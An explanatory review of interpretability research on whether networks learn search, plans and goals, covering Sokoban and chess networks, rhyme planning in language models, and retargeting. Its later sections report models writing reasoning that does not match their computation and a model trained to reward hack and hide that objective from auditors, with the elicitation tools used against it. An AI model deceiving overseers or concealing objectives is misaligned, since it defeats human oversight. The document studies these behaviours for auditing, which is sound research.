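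| Direction in which the player leaves each square | 72.3 | 7.1 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 |

The probes for the next box and for the player's direction have respectable results in the first column, but the network barely uses the information in the form they read. The probe for pushes is different. Its success rate rises to 82.5% if a case counts as a success when any one of the three alternative directions works without an obvious dead end. It also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

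Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowers the score by 0.1 points. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, the network then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an action for waiting, and the less they penalized waiting, the more it replaced circling. Training had apparently taught the network to gain time for computation, which would not benefit a policy that only looked up stored answers.

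### How the Sokoban network builds its plans

A later study by the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of the mechanism. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state, each of which holds one number per square, and could read the plan directly from 59 of them, which they call path channels. For example, a channel for pushes to the right has high values on the squares from which the player will push a box right.

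Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 6. The network's weights first mark "right" at column 2, where the pushing would start, and at column 5, from which one more push reaches the target. Other weights copy each mark to the next square along the route, forward from the box and backward from the target. In an idealized version that copies one square per round, the next round marks columns 3 and 4, which completes the route.

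If column 4 has a wall, the network puts negative values there. The same copying weights carry these values back toward the box, where they weaken the mark for "right". A mark for "down" on the box's square may then be stronger. Marks for different directions on the same square suppress each other until only the strongest is left, and the network follows it.

Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Writing to the channels for the player's movement changed the action as intended in 53.2% of cases, against at most 20.7% for the earlier probe, which had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. After the copying weights were multiplied by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only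 on 10 by 10 boards. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same main parts.

The copying weights encode where a push moves a box, so they are part of a learned world model. It is less clear whether the whole process counts as search. In 2024 the group concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They had found no stored value for each plan, and the benefit of extra time didn't track how many positions a standard search program had to examine. The 2025 paper describes two routes competing on the same board and claims to have found an internal optimizer that acts as an agent. But the routes compete square by square, and no part of the described mechanism adds up a score for a complete route. The mechanism fits Wentworth's broad definition of search better than it fits the idea of a program that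 lists candidates and scores each one.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is an amortized policy because it learned from the results of searches run by an earlier version. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares.

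The study used 22,500 chess puzzles, the 2.5% of an initial 900,000 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added. Then they copied the state of one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. They chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela and little effect on the weaker network, so that simple heuristics would mostly miss the difference. In layer 10, copying the state of the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The altered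 square and the square where the first move lands also matter, for obvious reasons. Among the remaining squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which takes 50% down to 37%.

Of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares, one often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe, given the square where the first move lands, identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

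A network could produce some of these results by memorizing whole combinations, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook, without working out what each move leads to. Another experiment makes this less likely. Some parts of the network pass information along the lines on which a particular piece moves. Blocking these parts from passing on what a piece could do from its future square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

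Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This behavior varied greatly from one position to another.

The most important complication is that Leela sometimes looks ahead correctly and still plays the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would play if its later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output didn't. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with a probe accuracy of up to 79%, compared with 90% on solved ones. But the last layers replaced the solution, usually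 with a quiet, safe move. In nearly half of the puzzles, the solution ended in checkmate, and about half of those needed only two moves by the winning side.

The training objective doesn't explain this. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average. They then shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer away from concern with the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. A network can therefore contain working look-ahead that doesn't decide its move, so a researcher could predict the wrong move from the look-ahead alone or underestimate what the network had computed from its moves alone.

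### How far the planning goes

Researchers chose these tasks because they reward planning. Sokoban is a standard planning benchmark, and Guez and colleagues built their medium-difficulty set from levels that another trained network had failed ten times. Jenner and colleagues discarded 97.5% of their puzzles. These are sensible ways to find planning if it exists, but they can't show how often networks plan. Like chess, Sokoban is also a narrow test of Kwa and Wentworth's conjecture, because its board is fully visible and its rules never change.

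The evidence from other settings is thinner. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without recurrent memory, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied model-free recurrent agents in an open-ended foraging world. The agents returned to places they had visited, explored where they were uncertain, and encoded locations relative to the world instead of to themselves. Planners often do these things, but a policy with memory and well-learned responses could also do them without planning.

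The architecture probably matters as well. The DRC has a place in memory for every square and applies the same weights everywhere, so it only has to learn once that a push moves a box one square. Its planning has a limited range. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however much time it had. The grid robot's searching program would need only more memory to solve the larger ones.

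The Sokoban network's plan is somewhat modular, since it occupies channels that a researcher can list, erase and rewrite. The planning process is much less modular, because the copying weights that extend a route also encode what a push does. An engineer therefore couldn't replace the search and keep the world model. Flint suggested that a planner might mix search and world model in a similar way, though the Sokoban network does store its plan where a researcher can read it. In Leela, the parts that trace how pieces move probably serve simpler purposes too.

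There is least evidence for a represented objective. Some channels in the Sokoban network mark the targets, but the targets are already in the input, as the marked square is for the grid robot. The interventions by Bush and colleagues changed the route but not the task. The network behaves as if it preferred short routes, which matches its training, which deducted points for each step. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found no sign that the values in the path channels count steps. The network usually takes a short route because the marks spreading from its two ends meet sooner, and they used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. So part of what looks like the network's objective is a side effect of how quickly the marks spread, and a probe for a stored preference for short routes might find nothing.

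## World models, plans and goals inside language models

Looking ahead helps in Sokoban and chess, and researchers know in advance what a plan in either game would look like. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text, and it is less obvious why this would produce plans. Researchers describe the resulting models in two opposed ways.

On one account, a language model is like a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits. Each circuit takes only a few sequential steps, and the input determines which ones run. The network can hold a vast number of circuits because they are in superposition, meaning that they overlap in the same neurons. The circuits must correct the errors this overlap causes, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report evidence of such correction.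 Defenders of this shallow-circuit account use it to explain how models can do so much without relentlessly pursuing goals. If they are right, language models show much agent-like behavior with very little agent-like structure. Defenders expect a model that fails at a task to try another familiar strategy and rarely work out a new one from the details of the failure. They also expect safety training to work circuit by circuit, because no central objective coordinates the circuits.

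Tom Cunningham's draft essay *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the simpler claim that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should matter more for models than for people. A typical person might play chess slightly better than chmess, a variant with altered rules, while a typical language model would play chess far better. A model can still do a rare task that splits into common ones, such as a request to both multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia.

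The theory also explains why long tasks are harder. If each step has a 2% chance of being unlike anything in the training data, a task with 10 steps has an 18% chance of containing such a step, and a task with 100 steps has an 87% chance. But the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham could reply that newer models have trained on more tasks, or are better at splitting them. Without a measure of similarity to the training data that is independent of whether the model succeeds, it is hard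 to see what would refute the theory.

*Against LLM Reductionism* objects that calling a model "just" a lookup table suggests rote memorization, although there is evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. The comparison also leaves open whether a model searches, because shallow parts can be combined into a network that does. A single logic gate is as shallow as a circuit can be, yet engineers can build any time-limited computation from gates. A model that splits an unfamiliar task into familiar ones is already doing something like the recursive search that Wentworth describes.

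### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence for internal plans comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning, in which a model chooses the rhyme first and writes a line that leads to it, from improvising, in which it writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

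Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one does several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model with 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given input, to reproduce what the neurons compute. Many features stand for something a person can name, and the researchers traced which ones influenced which. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began writing the second line.

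They then edited the original network. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the last word of the line, but only when they made the edit at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, setting up a comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing them changed the middle of the line to suit "habit" instead.

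The planned word can therefore be decoded, and it has a causal effect on the output. Because the final edits changed the original network, the result doesn't rest entirely on the replacement model. But the replacement model leaves errors that nobody can interpret, and it takes the original network's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the network attended to one token and not another. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They found planned words in about half of the poems, and they can't tell whether the other half had no plan or the features missed it.

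The same study also supports the lookup-table description. To add 36 and 59, the network estimates that the sum is near 92. In parallel, it uses a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. The same feature is active when the network predicts times in a list of astronomical measurements and when it works out a journal's publication year from its volume number. A memorized entry can therefore be part of a procedure that the network uses in many contexts.

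The network uses two paths at once to find the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer became Sacramento. The other path goes directly from Dallas to Austin.

### Plans that a model holds but does not use

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a future word as planned only if the model has an internal representation of the word that causes it both to produce the word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning). Showing that a probe can read the future word is not enough.

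The experiments covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a sentence describes someone who handles financial records, and the model has to continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features fivefold where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. This satisfies both conditions, but the plan reaches only one word ahead.

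Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then ended the next line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each new line and checked whether the remaining words made the models more likely to produce the new rhyme. The models usually produced it about as often after the original line. The exceptions, where the new line did help, were mostly short phrases such as "in the night".

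Ma and Rui (2026, *Where's the Plan?*) looked for a rhyme plan at the line break in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could decode the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with the one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer, though with only five pairs of poems the plausible range is 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. These models kept relying on the internal state at the rhyme word itself, so the rhyme information at the line break was not causally used, even though the probe could decode it.

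*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting implicit planning in 23 open models. Researchers could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, by steering the models' internal states. According to Ma and Rui, however, the place where steering worked in most of these models was the last word of the first line. An edit there is close to changing the word the user typed. It is weak evidence of a plan for the same reason that overwriting the grid robot's copy of the target coordinates is weak evidence of an objective. A change in the middle of the next line would be better evidence, and *What's the plan?* includes such changes in its definition of planning.

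Planning becomes more common as models grow, but size doesn't guarantee it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model lacked the planning found in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that how models train may explain this. At first, a model learns by predicting each token of text written by someone else. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" by predicting "an", the text supplies "an" anyway. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from its own earlier words, which should favor planning more strongly. None of these experiments tested this explanation.

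### Unspoken words and a useless key

A larger claim about internal organization comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), another Anthropic study. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the internal state h would affect the network's final internal state, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

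J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an internal state by J and converting the result to word scores gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

Only a few of these representations are strongly active at a time. When all of them are suppressed, the model can still write fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. After a model was trained to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, its behavior improved in uninterrupted conversations too. Suppressing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

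This comes closer to the modular sense than the evidence from poems does, because many circuits seem to read from and write to a small shared store. But the store isn't itself a world model, a search process or an objective, and shallow circuits that pass results to one another would need something like it too. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

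Goals are harder to find, since a language model usually gets its goal from the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids described in text. Probes could read a rough map, including the goal's location, and several upcoming moves from the model's activations. In a further test, the grids also contained a key that had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, it collected the key about two thirds of the time.

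Keys usually matter in games, so the model probably learned this attraction from text. It looks more like one of the context-dependent drives of shard theory than a second objective, because it is weak and appears only when a key is in view. The researchers used fully visible grids partly because language models, including the leading ones they tried, did badly when part of the grid was hidden. Newer models may do better, but the study still leaves out the partly hidden environments that matter most for Wentworth's problem.

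### World models limited to actions that work

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici, Richens and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues to agents that are competent with only some actions. An affordance is a state paired with an action that will probably have its intended result there. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's gripper is next to the block, but not when the gripper is across the room. A partial world model predicts results only for affordances.

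The tasks are again sequences of at most n actions, outcomes and goals. The agent's regret may exceed ζ on some tasks, but the probability of this on a randomly drawn task must be below δ. An observer can then recover a partial model P̂ from its choices, with

P( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

where φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( δ(1 − δ) )

If n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, then φ is 0.055 and ρ is 0.44, and the probability of an error of 0.105 or more is at most 2.8%. If δ is 0.4 instead, the upper bound on the probability is about 45. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at this depth.

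The original theorem required reasonable performance on every goal in its class, while this one allows complete failure on some. That makes it more realistic, but it adds the assumption that failures on different tasks are independent. A robot that is wrong about one slippery square will fail most tasks that depend on that square, so its failures will be clustered rather than independent.

The paper describes its agents as achieving "language-conditioned intents", but its proof uses tasks written in formal logic and applies to any deterministic policy that does well enough, whether or not it processes language. The proof shows that the partial model can be recovered from such a policy, and a lookup table of good bets would meet its conditions.

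The experiments instead test whether a language model is a better planning aid when it predicts only the results of feasible actions. On a simulated table, a robot arm had to move blocks close together. A language model listed the feasible actions and predicted what each would do. A separate program used these predictions in a small tree search, scoring the predicted states with the true reward function. With three blocks, the version that considered every action found no reward in four simulated attempts and didn't finish within 10 steps. The version restricted to feasible actions found a reward after 2.75 attempts on average and finished in 5 steps. When ordinary code, instead of the language model, generated an exact list of feasible actions, the task took 2 steps.

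The gain comes from having fewer branches. If 20 actions are available at each step and only 4 are feasible, there are 3.2 million five-step plans, of which 1,024 are feasible. The evidence is weak because each condition had four runs. With seven blocks, the restricted version scored 0.21 and the unrestricted version −0.84, but the restricted version's scores had a standard deviation of 0.62.

Engineers built the whole controller with agent structure, using the language model as its world model, the program as its search process and the reward function as its objective. A language model can also serve as all three by itself if it writes down its intermediate steps.

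### Search carried out in writing

Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it can't compute for longer when the next token is harder to predict. *LLMs and computation complexity* gives the example of SHA1, a function that scrambles its input, applied 500 times in a row. As far as anyone knows, this takes at least 500 sequential steps, too many for a single pass through a 100-layer transformer.

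Longer text doesn't help unless the network writes something useful in it. Inside the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when it passes from one token to the next. A chain of steps can therefore continue past the last layer only if the network writes a token and reads it back in at the first layer. With 100 layers and 1,000 passes, the longest chain runs through 100,000 layers, but only one token links the last layer of each pass to the first layer of the next. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each link carries at most 17 bits. This limit applies only to what a late layer can pass to an early one. The network's memory is much larger, because later layers can still use the internal states of all the earlier tokens.

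A language model can search by writing out intermediate steps. To find a route across a grid, it can list the open squares one move from the start, then those two moves away, and so on until it reaches the marked square. Each forward pass only has to find a neighboring square and check it against the map. The model can also write a plan, identify a flaw and try another. The whole process takes in a goal and returns a plan, as Wentworth's definition requires, even if no single pass resembles search.

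A Turing machine's control unit is a small fixed table that gives the symbol to write and the direction to move for each combination of internal state and current symbol. With a long enough tape, a suitable table can run any program, including a search. So a language model could be nothing but a lookup table and still search by using its own text as the tape. Defenders of the shallow-circuit account concede that long written reasoning complicates it.

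Whether the system contains a search depends on what we count as part of it. A single pass through the network takes the text so far as input and may contain no search. If the system is the network together with its text, then the goal, the candidate plans and the reasons for rejecting them are all inside it, and an experimenter can rewrite any of them.

Kwa and Wentworth's conjecture gives a reason to draw the boundary around the whole loop rather than the network alone. Its premise is about something that steers the world, and a single pass only produces a token. If the evidence of steering comes from the whole loop, the conclusion about structure should be about the whole loop too. The network's own structure still matters because an engineer may put the same network into a different loop, with another prompt or without room to reason, and only what is in the network will carry over.

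### Whether the text matches the computation

Rewriting a model's text is a good way to control its search only if the text takes part in the search. In the grid study, GPT-OSS-20B gave one move a probability close to 1 after it had finished reasoning, yet different runs on the same grid could end in different moves. The runs differed only in the text the model had written, so the text must have determined the move. The model's internal states also changed. Probes could recover more of the map and longer plans before the reasoning, and were better at recovering the next move afterwards.

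A model's move can depend on the text without depending on the reasons given there. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the traced features showed that it was. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no trace of a real calculation. In the third case, the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backward from the hint and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint, the written reasoning arrived at the new number. Changing the hint in the square root problem didn't change the answer.

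The network's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was also wrong. When asked, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had presumably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and had learned separately how to add.

These cases come from one 2024 model, on prompts the researchers chose, so they don't show how often a current model's text doesn't match its computation. The workspace study found that newer models also form intermediate judgments that never appear in their output, such as a suspicion that a search result contains hidden instructions, so someone reading the text would miss part of the reasoning even if every written step were accurate.

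## Interpretability strategies that need an explicit search process or objective

Whether a trained system contains a search process and a stored goal matters for safety because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A 10 by 10 grid has about 10^30 possible wall arrangements, and a tester who tried a million a second for a year would cover about 3 × 10^13 of them. If the marked square and the robot's charger were in the same place on every grid tested, the results couldn't show which of the two the robot was heading for. An engineer who found the charger's coordinates stored as the goal in the searching program could predict that the robot would ignore the marked square if someone moved it, and that it would find its way to the charger around walls nobody had tested.

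Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* makes the general argument that agent-like behavior on some inputs need not carry over to others, while agent-like structure implies agent-like behavior on all inputs. Dovetail therefore regards the structure as the dangerous part. The claim about structure is a little too strong, because a system with a stored goal can pursue it competently on new inputs only if its world model still applies and it has enough computing time. The Sokoban network, for example, plans its pushes but still failed in corridors on larger boards. Even so, an engineer who knows a system's goal at least knows what it will keep attempting when it fails.

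### Just retarget the search

If a goal sits in one place, an engineer might also be able to change it. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search process, one that accepts many different goals. He also assumes some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that a trained system ends up with concepts that match ours. In particular, the system must have a concept that would serve as a good target, such as what the user intends, or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The engineer then

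1. finds that concept inside the system,
2. finds the search process, and
3. sets the search's goal input to the concept.

For the grid robot's searching program, this only requires overwriting two coordinates. The same edit works on the compass rule, which has no search, so being able to redirect a system by editing its goal input doesn't prove that the system searches. Search matters because it should make the system competent at goals that weren't in its training.

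Wentworth claims that the method would completely remove the inner alignment problem of making a system's own objective match the one its developers chose. Developers would still have to choose the right objective. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong objective could be disastrous. He also expects that engineers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search is still half-formed, to keep a misaligned system from emerging before they can retarget it.

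### What can go wrong at each step

A concept has to be precise to serve as a search target. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a model may well have concepts for the things people care about, but that these could be very fuzzy. Fuzziness is more harmful in a goal than in a description, because a search looks for whatever scores highest. Suppose a model's concept of a satisfied user covers both people whose problem is solved and people who have stopped complaining. The two usually go together, so the concept works well for predicting text. But a search aimed at it might settle on closing the user's account, which stops the complaints without solving the problem. Wentworth expects that engineers will have to build the target from the system's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values".

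An engineer also has to be able to find the search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns against expecting a network to have an optimizer module that is clearly separate from the rest of the network. The Sokoban network supports this warning, since its route-extending weights also encode what a push does. The strategy can still work despite this overlap, because the engineer wants to change only the goal. It fails if the goal is spread over a table or a large collection of heuristics, because editing one heuristic leaves the others directed at the old outcome.

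Even a clean goal input may not be enough for retargeting to work. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined retargeting the chess engine Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible. Its search could use the new goal, but its rules for judging whether a move helps to win would no longer apply, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter expects most trained systems to be specialized like this, because specialized heuristics multiply the speed of a search. Wentworth, by contrast, thinks heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Chess engines are a poor guide to who is right, because their designers only wanted them to win. A system trained on thousands of goals would gain less from heuristics that serve only one.

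An engineer must also choose which goal to replace. Suppose a robot must get through a locked door to reach a marked square. It calls its search with the goal "marked square", and that search calls itself with the goal "key". If the engineer sets the goal of every call to "marked square", the robot never fetches the key. Wentworth therefore wants to retarget only the outermost call. He thinks this could work even on people, since they take on quite arbitrary jobs, although a person hardwired to a single target would be very unlike a normal human. Another commenter doubted Wentworth's assumption about search. They granted that a trained system could have this architecture, but expected search to play a minor role.

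Wentworth suggests that if his assumptions are false, a system without retargetable search may not be very dangerous anyway. One reason not to rely on this is that Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network that beats most humans without any search loop around it.

### Looking for search without a definition

An engineer also needs to know what a learned search looks like. *Searching for Search*, by two researchers at Conjecture, starts from the observation that familiar search programs all narrow a large space of candidates to one solution. Like Hubinger and colleagues, the essay counts one bit of optimization for each halving of the candidates, and it examines where those bits come from.

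A search process need not work by trying candidate plans. Chess masters remember real positions well because they store groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed at random. People planning a long trip first work out what any plan must include, such as a flight and a way to the airport. A network that searched like this would search over constraints or its own compressed concepts, and a probe trained to find candidate plans would find none. The form of the goal is just as uncertain. In some route-finding programs it is a coordinate, in Monte Carlo tree search it is a function that evaluates positions, and nobody knows what it would be in a learned search.

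Negative results are therefore hard to interpret, and so are positive ones. A probe that seems to read "king safety" from a chess network may instead be detecting the number of pieces left on the board. Editing the network would be a better test, but the essay asks what it would mean to make a network believe that the king is safe without changing many related beliefs.

A 2024 reply, *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to supply the missing definition of search. Its definition covers any process that generates sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), repeatedly replaces them with new sets, and ends by choosing an action. The reply concludes that this is correct but too broad to be useful, since even a thermostat can count as searching over "up" and "down". It proposes looking instead for substeps, such as generating, evaluating, comparing or eliminating options. This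 seems more practical, because an experimenter can test whether a network assigns a score to an option. The reply also points out that many processes that qualify as search have no overall goal for an engineer to find, which is a bigger problem for retargeting than the lack of a definition.

### Moving the cheese

The closest thing to a test of retargeting used the maze network that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examined a layer about halfway through the network, where 128 channels each hold a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of the channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. These channels' values were then replaced with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, the network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed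 in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the preferred move changed in 11%.

Next they set a single number, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value at a location of their choice. The network often went toward that location and ignored the real cheese. They scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to each step of the direct route:

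P_path = (π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_t|s_t))^(1/t)

In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are not success rates, since a network that gave each step of a ten-step route a probability of 0.647 would walk the route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% with 0.695, though it might stray and still arrive. The edits worked worst for squares far from the path to the top right corner, where the network tended to go anyway. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

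The retargeting is also partial because the edit changes where the network registers cheese, much as holding a picture of cheese up to a camera would, but doesn't change how strongly the network is attracted to it. The researchers call the channels goal representations, but the cheese's position was already in the input, like the coordinates of the marked square. The pull toward the corner also survived. Adding a vector of activations associated with the corner strengthened the pull, but subtracting the same vector didn't weaken it.

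The researchers also did not find a search process. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner should care about the steps, so it would have no extra reason to go for cheese just behind a wall. The network's attraction to such cheese fits a learned response to nearby cheese.

*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt on a more demanding game, Craftax, where the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters and no built-in planning. Probes could predict which subgoal it was pursuing, but probes on the raw game state did just as well, and steering the agent with the probes' vectors didn't change its goal. The researcher had more success training copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for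 killing cows, and transplanting only the weights that changed most into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 transplanted weights were enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task.

But finding those weights meant first training an agent on the new goal, which retargeting should make unnecessary. Different goals also seemed to have their own weights, with no common place where researchers could insert an arbitrary goal. The study concludes that the agent has goal-specific reflexes that researchers can partly retarget, but no long-range reasoning that they can retarget.

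Language models are a better prospect, because they get a new goal with every prompt. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied models that were writing code in several steps, for example to implement a sorting method. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, encode the next subgoal. Inserting what these heads encode into a context with a different programming language made the model carry out the same subgoal in that language, using different tokens. The representation is therefore separate from any particular way of achieving the subgoal, as a retargetable goal would have to be. But it encodes the next step of a task, which corresponds to an inner call in Wentworth's scheme, and changing that step may not change the purpose of the whole task.

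### Audits for hidden objectives

None of these experiments involved a system that was hiding its goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, and then to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

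This is encouraging, but a planted objective is probably easier to find than one that emerges by itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models trained on a narrow topic with the same models before that training. The difference in internal activity revealed the topic even on unrelated text, and it masked the traces of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that such signals are artificially strong, and that realistic training on varied data would leave weaker, more scattered ones. Auditors of models with planted objectives also know that there is something to find, and someone has already described it in a sentence. An objective that nobody planted may not have a one-sentence description. In one respect, though, planted objectives may be harder to find, because developers train test models not to reveal them, while a natural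 quirk might be easy to see.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tried to correct for the first problem by mixing in ten times as much unrelated data. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They reasoned that a model must represent a secret to act on it, so they looked inside the models. This is a small version of the inference from behavior to structure, and a fairly safe one, because it requires only that some internal state carry the information. Tools that read the models' internal states helped an automated auditor guess the secrets, but the best methods in every setting used only text. They began the model's answer for it ("My secret is:") and let it continue.

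Sheshadri and colleagues then compared such tools on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a language model, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviors, two methods of instilling the behavior, and two methods of training the model not to confess. An automated investigator questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

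| Investigator's extra tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None, only conversation | 35.5 |
| Another model writes openings of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0 |
| Another model writes prompts that make the target produce the user's side | 53.2 |
| Another model writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6 |
| Steering the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3 |

Tools that read or change internal states raised the average success rate only on the models that were easiest to audit, from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered it slightly on the models trained more robustly against confessing. Part of the problem was that the investigator did not always use the evidence. For example, when one tool displayed concepts related to the format of test inputs for a model that cheated on programming tests, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

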